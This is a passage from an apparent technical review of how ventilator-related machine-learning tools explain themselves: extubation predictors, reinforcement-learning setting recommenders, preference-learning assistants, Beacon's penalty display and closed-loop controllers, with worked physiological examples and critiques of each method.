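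The published patient, a 78-year-old woman, was taking no breaths of her own, which any clinician would count against extubation. Her spontaneous respiratory rate still got a score of zero, because DeepLIFT scores an input's difference from a reference value, and the reference value was also zero. A display limited to the top-scoring inputs would have left out one of the most obvious facts about her.

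### Grouping the inputs

A chart with 25 bars is too much for a ward round, but the bars can be grouped. Jia and colleagues proposed six groups in 2023: oxygenation, ventilation, acid–base balance, haemodynamics (heart rate and blood pressure), psychology and general patient information. The simplest way to score a group is to add up the scores of its members. The clinician can then see how far acid–base balance, for instance, counted for or against extubation.

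Adding up the contributions within a group can also hide important information. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is good only because they are receiving a high fraction of oxygen, which is a strong reason for caution. If the high oxygen fraction contributes +0.20 towards staying on the ventilator and the good saturation contributes −0.18, the oxygenation group scores only +0.02, and oxygenation seems hardly to matter. A grouped display should therefore show the positive and negative parts separately and let the user open the group to see each contribution.

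Some inputs also belong to more than one group. Carbon dioxide in the blood reflects both how well the patient is ventilated and the acid–base balance, so someone has to decide which group its score counts toward. Jia and colleagues planned an alternative in which the groups become part of the model. Fuzzy logic, which uses rules that allow partial answers such as "somewhat acidic", would convert the raw values into a rating for each group. A neural network would then make its prediction from these ratings, although the network itself would still need explaining.

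A smaller problem is that a positive score favours staying intubated in the 2021 paper, while bars to the right favour extubation in the 2023 paper. A clinician who learned one chart could read the other backwards, so each end of the scale needs a label in words.

### What would have to be different

Feature importance gives little idea of what would change the prediction. For that, a clinician needs a counterfactual explanation, and finding one is an optimisation problem. If x is the patient's inputs and f is the model, the software searches for an imaginary patient c that solves:

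minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) < 0.5

The function d measures the distance between the real and imaginary patients, and 0.5 is the York model's threshold for "ready". Developers have to decide how to compare changes in different units, such as ten heartbeats a minute and ten points of blood pressure. The York model does this by scaling all its inputs to run from 0 to 1. Developers also have to lock inputs that cannot change, such as age. Jia and colleagues used DiCE, which can produce several different counterfactuals so that a clinician can pick the most realistic.

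The model's output for the 78-year-old woman was 0.93, a prediction that she was very unlikely to be ready to breathe without the ventilator. The published counterfactual changes nine of the 25 inputs, which lowers the output to 0.17.

| Input | Recorded | Counterfactual | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen fraction | 100% | 40% | Staff set it, but her lungs determine what is safe |
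| PEEP | 10 cmH₂O | 5 cmH₂O | Staff set it, but her lungs determine what is safe |
| Ventilator mode | Mainly controlled breaths | Mode that allows and supports her own breaths | Staff set it, but she has to breathe |
| Mean airway pressure | 14 cmH₂O | 10 cmH₂O | Mostly follows from the settings |
| Sedation score | −1 (drowsy) | 0 (alert and calm) | Staff can reduce sedation, but she has to stay calm |
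| Breaths of her own | 0 per minute | 24 per minute | She has to take them |
| Breathing trial | No result | Passed | Staff can run it, but she has to pass |
| Arterial oxygen | 124 mmHg | 118 mmHg | Her lungs and the oxygen fraction |
| Heart rate | 119 | 110 | Her condition and treatment |

The two oxygen rows need to be read together because clinicians divide arterial oxygen by the oxygen fraction to judge how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. The woman's ratio is 124 ÷ 1.00 = 124, which indicates badly impaired lungs. In the counterfactual it is 118 ÷ 0.40 = 295, which is far better but still below the 400 or more of a healthy adult. The counterfactual patient has healthier lungs, since she gets almost as much oxygen into her blood from gas that contains much less of it.

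So the row "oxygen fraction: 100% to 40%" is not an instruction to turn down the oxygen. If a nurse did that while the woman's lungs stayed the same, her arterial oxygen would fall to about 50 mmHg (124 × 0.40), which is dangerously low. This is an estimate, because the ratio varies somewhat with the oxygen fraction. Jia and colleagues suggest that such an example could help clinicians identify actions to take, and some rows could, since staff can lighten sedation or try a breathing trial. But a display that lists all nine changes in the same format mixes things that staff can do with signs that the patient has recovered. It would be safer to use the heading "The model would predict readiness for a patient like this" and list the two types of change separately.

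The model also makes little use of arterial oxygen, the measurement that shows the lungs have improved. When the researchers restored it to 124 mmHg in the counterfactual, the output rose only from 0.168 to 0.169. A more revealing test would be to enter an oxygen setting of 40% with an arterial oxygen of 50 mmHg, as if someone had followed the false instruction. If the output stayed low, the model would be treating a low oxygen setting as favorable regardless of its effect on the patient.

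Other rows of the counterfactual are implausible together. PEEP drops by 5 cmH₂O, but plateau pressure stays at 19 cmH₂O and tidal volume at 541 mL. Driving pressure would therefore rise from 9 to 14 cmH₂O, and compliance would fall from about 60 to 39 mL/cmH₂O. The imaginary patient's lungs would transfer oxygen much better but also be much stiffer. The search produces this unlikely recovery because it looks for small changes in the inputs without accounting for how the lungs link them.

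Users can also construct a counterfactual by hand. In Chen and colleagues' prototype, the 66-year-old man's predicted chance of success rose from 35.1% to 72.5% when someone entered healthier values for seven inputs at once, including oxygenation, compliance and PEEP. This confirms that the model gives a healthier patient a better chance, but it doesn't show which of the seven changes mattered most or how to make this patient healthier.

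### Rules that stand in for the model

Another approach is to replace the complicated model with a surrogate, a model simple enough to read, for one patient or a small group of similar patients. One popular method, LIME, creates many imaginary patients similar to the real one and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with the most similar patients counting most. The weights in that sum serve as feature importance scores.

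A related method, Anchors, produces an if-then rule. *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (2020) describes an anchor as a set of conditions that is locally sufficient for the model to give its prediction with high precision. A made-up anchor for the York patient might be "If the oxygen fraction is above 60% and the patient has not completed a breathing trial, the model predicts 'not ready'." To test this rule, the software holds those two conditions fixed, varies the other inputs and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If the prediction stays the same in 96 of 100 cases, the rule's precision is 96%.

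A clinician can read a rule like this in seconds and see which patients it covers, but it is easy to misread. Its conditions are enough to produce "not ready", and other patients may get the same prediction for other reasons. Lowering the oxygen fraction to 55% would take the patient outside the rule without making the model predict "ready".

### How these explanations go wrong

The most basic problem is fidelity. The model's prediction differs from that of the made-up rule above in four of 100 cases, and for those four the explanation describes a decision the model did not make. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) warns that such explanations are approximations that can be inaccurate and misleading, and advises great care when using them in medicine. A precision figure helps a developer choose between rules, but a clinician cannot use it to tell whether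 a particular patient is one of the four.

Linked inputs, which are common in ventilator data, cause a different error. Chen and colleagues' model has 12 inputs, including tidal volume, peak pressure, PEEP and dynamic compliance. Dynamic compliance is tidal volume divided by the difference between peak pressure and PEEP. For the 66-year-old man, this gives 441 ÷ (18 − 8) = 44.1, the value that the prototype displayed. Software that tests the effect of compliance by substituting another patient's value, while leaving the other three inputs unchanged, gives the model a combination of values that no patient could have.

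SHAP also divides credit among related inputs. In Chen and colleagues' SHAP analysis, the rapid shallow breathing index and the ROX index both ranked low. Both depend on respiratory rate, and the credit for it may be split between them, so their low ranks don't show that respiratory rate is unimportant. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a guide for clinical researchers by Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), lists the assumption that inputs contribute independently as a limitation of SHAP.

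Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. They did not measure this instability, so it is unclear how large it would be for ventilated patients. A large effect would matter a great deal, because clinicians are most likely to want advice about patients near the boundary. Importance rankings can also shift with the training data, so a ranking from one model trained on one group of patients is not a general list of what matters for extubation. In Chaiken and colleagues' study, oxygen fraction and age over 60 were among the top predictors when the data contained only patients with at least 24 hours of ventilation, but dropped out of the top group when the researchers added shorter stays.

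Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who reads association as cause. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a well-known model that associated asthma with a lower risk from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because they received more aggressive care, so treating them less urgently because of the model could have killed them. Explanations of extubation models can mislead in the same way. Admission to a surgical department was the second-ranked feature in Chen and colleagues' model and raised the predicted chance of success, but moving a medical patient to a surgical ward would not improve his breathing.

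The York model has a subtler version of this problem. Staff change the ventilator mode and run a breathing trial because they already think the patient is improving. Both are inputs to the model and move the prediction towards "ready" when weaning is going well, so the prediction may reflect the clinicians' own judgement. An explanation that lists "supported breathing mode" as a reason for extubation describes the model accurately, but a physician who takes it as independent confirmation of her decision is counting the same evidence twice.

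### The argument for models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many of these problems are avoidable, and that for high-stakes decisions developers should use models people can follow directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful measurements such as PEEP rather than image pixels.

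The usual reply is that accuracy protects patients too, so rejecting an opaque model for a readable one could lead to more deaths if the opaque model catches more of the patients who would fail without the ventilator. Results that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 seem to support this. The neural network had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs.

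The gap may be smaller than it looks. The network's accuracy was 86%, against 82% for logistic regression and 87% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The AUCs may also not be comparable. For all five alternatives, the AUC is within 0.01 of the recall in the same table (0.76 and 76%, 0.83 and 84%, 0.61 and 61%, 0.74 and 74%, 0.77 and 77%). This pattern arises when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities and recall is averaged over both classes. Calculating AUC from yes-or-no predictions usually lowers it. The network's AUC of 0.94 and recall of 86% do not follow the pattern. If this is the explanation, the fair comparison is closer to 0.86 for the network against 0.83 for the best alternative.

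Newer studies have mixed results. Chen and colleagues got 0.861 from boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, and reported 0.756 to 0.785 for logistic regression. This is evidence against Rudin's view, though it comes from a single hospital. Chaiken and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.752 for logistic regression and 0.671 for boosted trees. The trees had done better on the training data, which suggests that they had learned quirks of those patients that did not carry over to new ones. Deep learning has no clear advantage either. Bakos and colleagues' pooled AUC was 0.85 for deep learning and 0.88 for conventional machine learning, with wide and overlapping margins of error, although many of the conventional models are also hard to interpret.

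A model can be readable in principle and still confuse people. Jia and colleagues point out that even linear models and decision rules are hard to interpret when they have many inputs of different kinds. Chaiken and colleagues, for example, built a model that can be misread because of how they coded one input. They used a language model to pick out details such as cough strength from respiratory therapists' notes, bedside information that most predictors lack. They coded a strong cough as 1, a weak cough as −1 and no mention of strength as 0. The notes mentioned cough strength for only 11% of patients, so a zero almost always means that nobody wrote it down, but a clinician could easily take it to mean an average cough.

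The same model linked a diagnosis of acute respiratory failure with a lower risk of failed extubation, which makes little clinical sense. Chaiken and colleagues suspect that staff may not record the diagnosis in patients who are on a ventilator for another reason, such as a head injury. The model's readability made this odd result easy to see and question.

A tool can be easy to follow and still be inaccurate. The Seattle hospitals already used a checklist of 19 yes-or-no questions, with two or more positive answers meaning high risk. In the test set, extubation failed in 81 patients who had a checklist result. The checklist had flagged 40 of them, and the logistic regression model flagged 59. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checklist, because staff gave extra care to the patients it flagged and may have prevented some failures, but a tool that misses half the failures is still a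 weak safeguard.

A product described as "interpretable" may contain a model that people can read directly or one that needs a separate tool to explain it. Zhang, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Predicting extubation failure in patients with cardiorespiratory decompensation*, call their risk calculator interpretable and list SHAP, one such tool, among the keywords. Rudin would reserve the term for models that people can read without one. A purchaser should ask whether the display shows the model's actual calculation or an approximation of it.

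For extubation, where most inputs are familiar clinical measurements, the evidence favours trying a good readable model first and asking developers of opaque models to show a clear gain on patients from another hospital. The York team and Chen and colleagues both compared their models with ordinary logistic regression, which assumes that each input has a steadily rising or falling effect unless the developer adds something more flexible. That assumption fits carbon dioxide poorly, because values that are too low or too high can both be bad signs. A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so clinicians can inspect every curve. Neither team tested one, so their results don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a model its clinicians can read.

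## Explaining a recommended or automatic change of ventilator settings

A system that recommends ventilator settings needs to explain more than one that only makes predictions, because the clinician has to accept or refuse a specific action. To decide, the clinician needs to know what the change is meant to achieve, what the alternatives are, its likely benefits and drawbacks, and how well past data support it. A closed-loop controller changes the settings before anyone has agreed, so staff need some of this information in advance.

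### A worked example: smaller, faster breaths

A hypothetical patient has a predicted body weight of 70 kg and takes no breaths of his own. The ventilator gives him 560 mL of gas 18 times a minute, with a PEEP of 10 cmH₂O. His compliance is 35 mL/cmH₂O and his arterial carbon dioxide is 40 mmHg. A recommender proposes a tidal volume of 420 mL and a rate of 24.

Minute ventilation, which is tidal volume multiplied by rate, stays at 10.08 L. Driving pressure is tidal volume divided by compliance, so it falls from 16 to 12 cmH₂O, below the limit of 15 that Su and colleagues use. Judged by these two numbers, the change protects the lungs and has no downside.

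There is a cost, because part of every breath is dead space, gas that fills the windpipe and other places where it cannot exchange oxygen and carbon dioxide with the blood. Here the dead space is 150 mL for large and small breaths alike. Only the remainder, called alveolar ventilation, clears carbon dioxide:

- Before: (560 − 150) × 18 = 7,380 mL per minute
- After: (420 − 150) × 24 = 6,480 mL per minute

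That is a fall of 12%. If the body keeps producing carbon dioxide at the same rate and nothing else changes, the arterial level rises in inverse proportion, to 40 × 7,380 ÷ 6,480, or about 46 mmHg. Blood pH would fall from 7.40 to about 7.35. Many patients tolerate this well, but a patient with a swollen brain might not, because carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels and raises the pressure inside the skull.

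A rate of 27 would prevent the rise, but it has drawbacks of its own.

| | Current | Proposed | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | 560 mL (8 mL/kg) | 420 mL (6 mL/kg) | 420 mL (6 mL/kg) |
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 24 | 27 |
| Driving pressure | 16 cmH₂O | 12 cmH₂O | 12 cmH₂O |
| Alveolar ventilation | 7.4 L/min | 6.5 L/min | 7.3 L/min |
| Expected carbon dioxide | 40 mmHg | About 46 mmHg | About 40 mmHg |
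| Time for each breath | 3.3 s | 2.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Mechanical power | 17.8 J/min | 15.8 J/min | 17.8 J/min |

The power figures come from a common simplified formula and ignore resistance in the airways. At 27 breaths a minute, the patient has less time to breathe out, and the energy delivered to his lungs each minute is back where it started. The choice depends on how much a rise in carbon dioxide matters for this patient. An explanation that states both effects could read:

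> Reduce tidal volume from 560 to 420 mL and raise the rate from 18 to 24 to limit stretch on the lungs. Driving pressure should fall from 16 to 12 cmH₂O. Carbon dioxide should rise from 40 to about 46 mmHg because dead space takes up a larger share of each smaller breath. A rate of 27 would hold carbon dioxide near 40 but leave less time to breathe out. The carbon dioxide estimates assume a dead space of 150 mL and use the 09:40 blood gas. Review this change first if the patient has a brain injury. Repeat the blood gas in 30 minutes.

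The figure of 46 mmHg is uncertain because it depends on the assumed dead space. If the dead space were really 200 mL, carbon dioxide would rise to about 49 mmHg. A system that estimates dead space instead of measuring it should therefore show a range for the predicted carbon dioxide.

Feature importance would supply very little of this explanation. It might show that low compliance influenced the proposal most, but not how the proposed change would affect carbon dioxide. It can also be misleading. For example, if the recommender scores each option, a patient's low blood pressure might lower every score by 3 points, while his stiff lungs lower only the score of the current settings, by 1 point. A chart explaining that score would put blood pressure first, although only the stiff lungs affected the choice. A recommender's explanation should therefore cover the difference between the proposed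 settings and the alternatives. A counterfactual could add that a compliance of 40 would bring driving pressure down to 14 without any change of settings, but it would also omit the proposed change's effect on carbon dioxide.

### How a recommender learns from treatment records

The example uses simple physiology, but many newer recommenders use offline reinforcement learning, which looks for a good sequence of actions in records of past treatment. "Offline" means that the software never experiments on a patient. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the recommender now in a silent trial, which has four main parts.

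The state is what the system knows about the patient at one moment. For IntelliLung, it consists of 26 variables, updated every hour. The action is the choice of settings, which covers the ventilator mode, respiratory rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and oxygen fraction. The reward is a number that scores each hour of treatment. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the system expects if it takes that action now and follows its own policy afterwards:

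Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here, s is the state, a is the action, r₀ is the reward in the first hour, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Yousuf and colleagues set it to 0.99 for one of their algorithms, so a reward one day away counts for 79% of its value and a reward three days away for about half.

Training begins with poor estimates of the Q-values. For each recorded hour, the software takes the reward that followed, adds the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next hour, and moves its estimate for the action taken towards that sum. After many passes through the records, it recommends the action with the highest Q-value. But it may greatly overestimate an action that clinicians rarely or never took, since nothing in the records corrects the mistake. Conservative Q-learning, the method in the silent trial,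 lowers the estimates for such actions.

Each part can support a different piece of the explanation. The state shows which information the system had and which it lacked. IntelliLung's published list of variables includes neither diagnosis nor sedation level, so the system had no information about the made-up patient's brain injury. A display should indicate that a fact is missing wherever that fact could reverse the advice.

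The system's possible actions show which alternatives it compared and which settings it does not control. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, an early recommender built on 44 patient features in four-hour steps. VentAI chose tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen fraction but not respiratory rate, and it selected tidal volumes of 5–7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as clinicians did. If it had proposed 420 mL for the made-up patient and nobody had raised the rate from 18, alveolar ventilation would have fallen by a third and carbon dioxide would have risen to about 61 mmHg. Such a recommender has to alert staff that the rate needs attention too.

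The Q-value ranks the options but has no clinical unit. A nurse who reads that the proposal scores −5.4 and the current settings −6.1 can tell only which option the system ranks higher. The version of IntelliLung in the silent trial calculates a separate score for each setting and adds them up, so a display could show which setting contributed most. However, separate scores don't account for interactions between settings. For a given patient, a rate of 24 gets the same score whatever the tidal volume, although a faster rate matters far more when the breaths are small.

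A Q-value also does not forecast carbon dioxide or driving pressure, so the system needs another model for that. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) describes a patient simulator that gives probabilities for the patient's next state, a kind of forecast clinicians could use. But if one model picks the action and another predicts its effects, the prediction may be accurate yet unrelated to why the first model chose that action. The display should therefore label the prediction as a forecast, not as the reason for the change.

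### What the system counts as success

The reward is the closest thing such a system has to a goal, and clinicians can read it without understanding the neural network. In the 2025 version of IntelliLung, the system earns up to one point an hour for keeping seven measurements within set ranges. Blood pH, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen each count twice as much as heart rate or blood pressure. The system also earns credit for ventilator-free days, and it loses one point for each hour of ventilation so that prolonging treatment cannot increase the reward.

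This reward includes neither driving pressure nor tidal volume. Its accepted ranges are 28–55 mmHg for carbon dioxide and 7.30–7.45 for pH. The made-up patient stays within both before and after the change, so those terms have the same value at 560 mL and 420 mL. If IntelliLung rated the smaller breath higher, the difference would have to come from what happened later to patients in the records. "Chosen to lower driving pressure" would be a good clinical reason for the proposal, but it would not accurately describe how the system arrived at it.

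The oxygen ranges are also worth displaying. The system gets credit for keeping arterial oxygen at 55–80 mmHg and saturation at 88–96%. In the training data that Theilen and colleagues describe, the averages were about 101 mmHg and just under 97%. With those average oxygen values and everything else in range, the system gets only half the available credit, so the reward favours less oxygen than clinicians typically gave. There are good reasons to avoid excess oxygen, but a nurse who sees a proposal to turn it down should be able to see the target behind the advice, because her unit may use a different one.

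Other developers have chosen different rewards. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that uses clinical notes as well as measurements and was trained with a reward taken from earlier work.

| System | What the reward favours | Effect of the made-up patient's change |
|---|---|---|
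| VentAI | Survival | None until the outcome is known |
| IntelliLung, 2025 version | Measurements in range, more ventilator-free days, less time on the ventilator | No immediate effect from carbon dioxide or pH |
| Yu and colleagues' recommender | Survival, less severe illness, lower driving pressure | The fall in driving pressure should count in its favour |
| Weng and colleagues' recommender | Rising oxygen saturation when it is below 95%, tidal volume under 10 mL/kg, oxygen under 60% | No effect from tidal volume, since both are below 10 mL/kg |

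A recommendation of 420 mL therefore means something different for each system. Yousuf and colleagues argue against a reward based only on deaths, because many things other than ventilation determine whether a patient survives. They checked whether patients with higher average Q-values also spent more time within the safe ranges. The correlation was 0.37 with their own reward and −0.04 with a reward based only on deaths, so the Q-values from the deaths-only reward carried almost no information about time in range. Even 0.37 is modest, and a high Q-value does not guarantee that a patient's measurements will stay in range.

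An explanation has to identify the version of the reward as well as the version of the software, because the reward may have changed. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2026) used multi-objective optimisation to compare how well candidate rewards serve several goals at once.

### How much support the advice has in the data

The clinicians working with Yousuf and colleagues divided each setting into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of them, about 7%, occurred in the records, and the researchers barred the system from choosing any other. This rules out combinations that clinicians avoid, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen. The system could still choose a combination that is common in general but untried in patients like the one being treated. Yousuf and colleagues also acknowledge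 that their system may propose an unsafe action if clinicians sometimes took it.

Clinicians would find it more useful to know how often others chose these settings for similar patients. VentAI was well suited to this because it stored its Q-values in a table, and developers could count the past cases behind each entry. Recommenders that use neural networks have no such table, so Yousuf and colleagues trained a second network to score how closely a pairing of patient and settings matched recorded practice, with higher scores for closer matches. The HybridIQL algorithm, which handles exact values as well as categories, scored −0.38, while factored conservative Q-learning, which picks from ranges, scored −28.53.

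Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians would be more likely to adopt HybridIQL because it stays close to what they already do. However, Theilen and colleagues' silent trial uses factored conservative Q-learning. That method's advice may be less unusual than the score suggests, since part of the gap could come from the use of ranges. When the researchers converted HybridIQL's own recommendations into ranges and then back into single values, its score fell from −0.38 to −35.99 using the most common value in each range, and to −2,452.91 using random values within the ranges.

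The system in the silent trial recommends ranges for ventilator settings. A range leaves room for judgement, but clinicians may assume that every value inside it is equally good, and Yousuf and colleagues warn that it could steer them towards a poor choice. The display could mark the best-supported value within the range. Readers of the trial's results will need to know how wide the ranges were, because a wide range is easier to match.

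Support in the data is closely related to output certainty, the system's stated confidence in its recommendation. According to Weng and colleagues, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi used conformal deep Q-learning in 2025 to make ventilator recommendations that take uncertainty into account. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its new estimates. If 90% of a model's estimates for patients kept out of training were within 4 points of the true value, a 4-point margin should cover the true value about 90% of the time, provided that new patients resemble the earlier ones. If the proposed settings score 12 ± 4 and the current ones 10 ± 4, the display should report no clear advantage and let the clinician keep the current settings.

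The guarantee holds only on average, so the margin may be too narrow for an unusual patient. Recommenders, unlike predictors, also have to estimate how a patient would have done on other settings. Developers cannot check those estimates directly against outcomes, because each patient receives only one set of settings.

Yu and colleagues take a simpler approach. Their network scores each recent time step in a patient's record, and they treat wide variation between the scores as a sign of uncertainty. During training, greater uncertainty sharply increases the penalty on actions missing from the data. Yu and colleagues suggest that the same measure of uncertainty could serve as a warning flag. Because it is not a probability, a display could use it to warn that the system is unsure about a patient, but not to report a confidence level such as 70%.

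### Systems that learn what clinicians prefer

Two clinicians may want different settings for the same patient, and some developers have the system learn these preferences. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which divides the work among several language-model modules called agents. One module examines the pressure and flow curves, another lists abnormalities, and others set the treatment goals and decide whether to change anything. If a change seems worthwhile, further modules propose settings, which conventional software then checks against fixed safety rules.

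The clinician can accept the proposal or reject it with a reason. If the clinician rejects it, the system goes back only to the step that the reason concerns. Once the clinician accepts, the system updates the clinician's profile, which has 12 categories, including a preference for small steps, the priority given to protecting the lungs, and a tendency to wait when information is incomplete. The system learns the profile with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that uses feedback on earlier choices to decide which option suits a given situation.

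This structure lets the display present, in a sensible order, the problem, the goal, the reason to act now, the proposed settings and the safety checks they passed. The safety checks are fixed rules, so the explanation of their results is exact. The rest is text from a language model, which may sound reasonable without matching what led to the proposal.

A system that learns a physician's preferences can also raise her acceptance rate simply by adapting to her habits. Suppose she usually rejects tidal volumes below 7 mL/kg. The system might learn to propose 500 mL for the made-up patient instead of 420 mL. She would accept more readily, but the driving pressure would be about 14 cmH₂O instead of 12. The display should therefore show the proposal with and without the adjustment, with a note that her earlier choices account for the difference.

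Li and colleagues' evaluation cannot show whether the system's advice is better or only more agreeable to clinicians. Experts reviewed 100 adjustment cycles and gave the full system 4.11 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.89 without the preference profile and 2.63 for the same language model alone. Rejections also tended to fall over 100 cycles with a single clinician. In a separate test on past records, the full system's predictions were closer to the settings that clinicians chose next. All of these measures improve when the system agrees with clinicians, and none shows that patients would do better.

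Speed is another limitation. Smaller language models running on a single graphics card took about five minutes per cycle. That may be acceptable for a planned adjustment but is far too slow when a patient's oxygen level suddenly drops.

The VentPilot recommender also combines treatment records with intensivists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic reports that VentPilot's developers used the records of 3,002 patients to build it. A display for VentPilot would need to present "patients tended to do better on these settings" and "intensivists tend to choose these settings" as separate reasons, because a clinician could accept one while doubting the other.

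### What the retrospective evaluations establish

Developers of these recommenders usually report an estimated return, which is the total reward they would expect if clinicians had followed the system. VentAI's estimated return was 83.3, compared with 51.1 for clinicians. In a second database, VentAI's was 84.1. In Yousuf and colleagues' test, factored conservative Q-learning had an estimated return of −5.42, compared with −8.83 for clinicians. The two systems' returns are on different scales, and neither is a survival rate or a count of days.

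Yousuf and colleagues estimated how their system's policy would have performed using fitted Q-evaluation, which trains another Q-function on past records. The estimate covers only what the reward includes, so if driving pressure is missing from the reward, a better return is no direct evidence of lower driving pressure. The method also becomes unreliable when the system's advice is far from recorded practice. In Yousuf and colleagues' experiments with converted ranges, it often overestimated the values badly or failed to converge.

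Comparing overall patterns of advice can also mislead. Yousuf and colleagues plotted clinicians' chosen tidal volumes next to an algorithm's, and the two distributions looked alike. When they took each patient's condition into account, the match was much worse for one algorithm than for another, with scores of −167.77 and −11.77. A system could recommend small breaths as often as clinicians do, but for the wrong patients. The silent trial will be a better test because it compares recommendations with clinicians' settings patient by patient. It will also record whether the two moved in the same direction and how long after a proposed change the clinicians made theirs.

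VentPilot's larger numbers of ventilator-free days are easier to understand than an estimated return, which also makes them easier to misuse. Nonalgorithmic points out that clinicians may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient's course is easy to manage. VentPilot also did better than clinicians on fitted Q-evaluation, but that separate result is in units of reward. A message such as "patients treated this way had five more ventilator-free days" should not appear beside a recommendation, because a clinician would reasonably take it as a promise about the current patient.

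### Drawing the conflict between goals

The Beacon Caresystem, the commercial recommender that Patel and colleagues later tested in patients with ARDS, shows goals and drawbacks more directly. In *Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences*, Rees, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) distinguish between showing a patient's physiology and showing the decision. A picture of stiff lungs helps with diagnosis, but a clinician choosing the oxygen setting needs to see the risk of too much oxygen next to the risk of too little.

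Beacon first adjusts a set of physiological equations to fit the patient's measurements. It then predicts the effects of different settings and gives each harmful effect a penalty. It adds up the penalties, searches for the settings with the lowest total and advises a step towards those settings. After a change, it waits 5–20 minutes for the effects to develop before giving new advice.

The screen shows the penalties as a shape inside a hexagon. An upward spike means too much ventilation, with high pressure, and a downward spike means too little, with acidic blood. The two right corners stand for too much and too little oxygen, and the two left corners for too much and too little support of the patient's own breaths. For the made-up patient, the proposed change would shorten the upward spike and lengthen the downward one, so users would see both effects at once. Users can also reveal the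 measurements behind each corner or simulate a change before making it. In one patient, simulating a cut in pressure support from 8 to 6 cmH₂O turned a lopsided shape into a balanced "bow tie".

Rees and colleagues examined data from 95 patients in two earlier studies and found distinct recurring shapes for balanced settings, too much or too little ventilation or support, and too much oxygen. They did not test whether clinicians read the shapes correctly or made better decisions with them. One of them worked for the company that makes the system.

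In Beacon, "optimal" means the lowest total penalty according to the system's own equations and preferences. One very ill patient had the balanced shape even though his airway pressure and blood acidity were severely abnormal, because every alternative had a higher total penalty. A clinician who glanced only at the shape could miss how ill he was, although colour coding helps by marking severe values in yellow or red.

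Charts of this kind can also distort the total penalty. Two equal penalties enclose a visible area if they are at neighbouring corners of the hexagon but form a thin line if they are at opposite corners, even though their sum is the same. Printing the total next to the hexagon would avoid the confusion. Rees and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties are a matter of opinion, and argue that showing the compromises lets clinicians debate the preferences and perhaps change them, which is harder to do with a Q-value.

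### When the ventilator makes the change itself

Trials of closed-loop control have mainly tested how well the devices regulate, and they provide little evidence on how the devices explain their adjustments. The ACTiVE trial found no clear gain in ventilator-free days. A newer trial tested a related but simpler task, controlling the flow of supplemental oxygen. CU Anschutz (2026) reports that 300 adults at four American hospitals were randomised to manual adjustment or automatic control by a device. Patients on the device spent 85% of the time in their target range, compared with 63% for those on manual adjustment. They also needed fewer manual adjustments, and serious adverse events were no more frequent.

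That trial did not test control of ventilator settings. The announcement comes from the university that led it. Time in range is the quantity the device regulates, so the result does not show that patients recovered faster. It shows that a simple controller can hold a target better than busy staff can. With such a controller, staff will adjust the oxygen less often and depend more on the display to know what has been happening.

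A controller may make dozens of small changes in a night, and if each one produced a message, staff would learn to ignore them all. Most of the explanation can be given before staff switch the controller on. For a controller such as INTELLiVENT-ASV, the screen should show which settings it will change, which measurement drives each one, the target ranges, the limits it may not cross, and which patients it does not suit. The nurse on the next shift needs the same summary, since she did not choose the targets. A preview of the next step, such as "oxygen will rise if saturation stays below 92%", would let her object before the change happens.

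While the controller is adjusting a setting, the display should show the old and new values next to the reading that led to the change. It should interrupt staff only for a large change, an approaching limit or measurements that disagree. For example, if a clot blocks blood flow to part of the lung, carbon dioxide can fall in the exhaled gas while rising in the blood. A controller that relied on exhaled gas might then reduce ventilation when the patient needs more. Showing the latest blood gas result and its age next to the exhaled value gives the nurse a chance to notice the disagreement.

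After a change, staff need to see whether it worked and how far the settings have moved over several hours. A controller can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. For example, if oxygen saturation stays at 94% all night while the controller raises the oxygen fraction from 35% to 65%, the patient looks stable on a monitor that shows only saturation. But the ratio of saturation to oxygen fraction has fallen from about 269 to 145, a sign that the patient's lungs are working much less well. The monitor should show the trend in ventilator support directly below the trend in saturation, with a warning well before the oxygen fraction reaches its upper limit. If the nurse takes over at that point, the ventilator should show which adjustments it has stopped making and keep the current settings until the nurse changes them.

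## Fitting explanations to the time available and to the user's expertise

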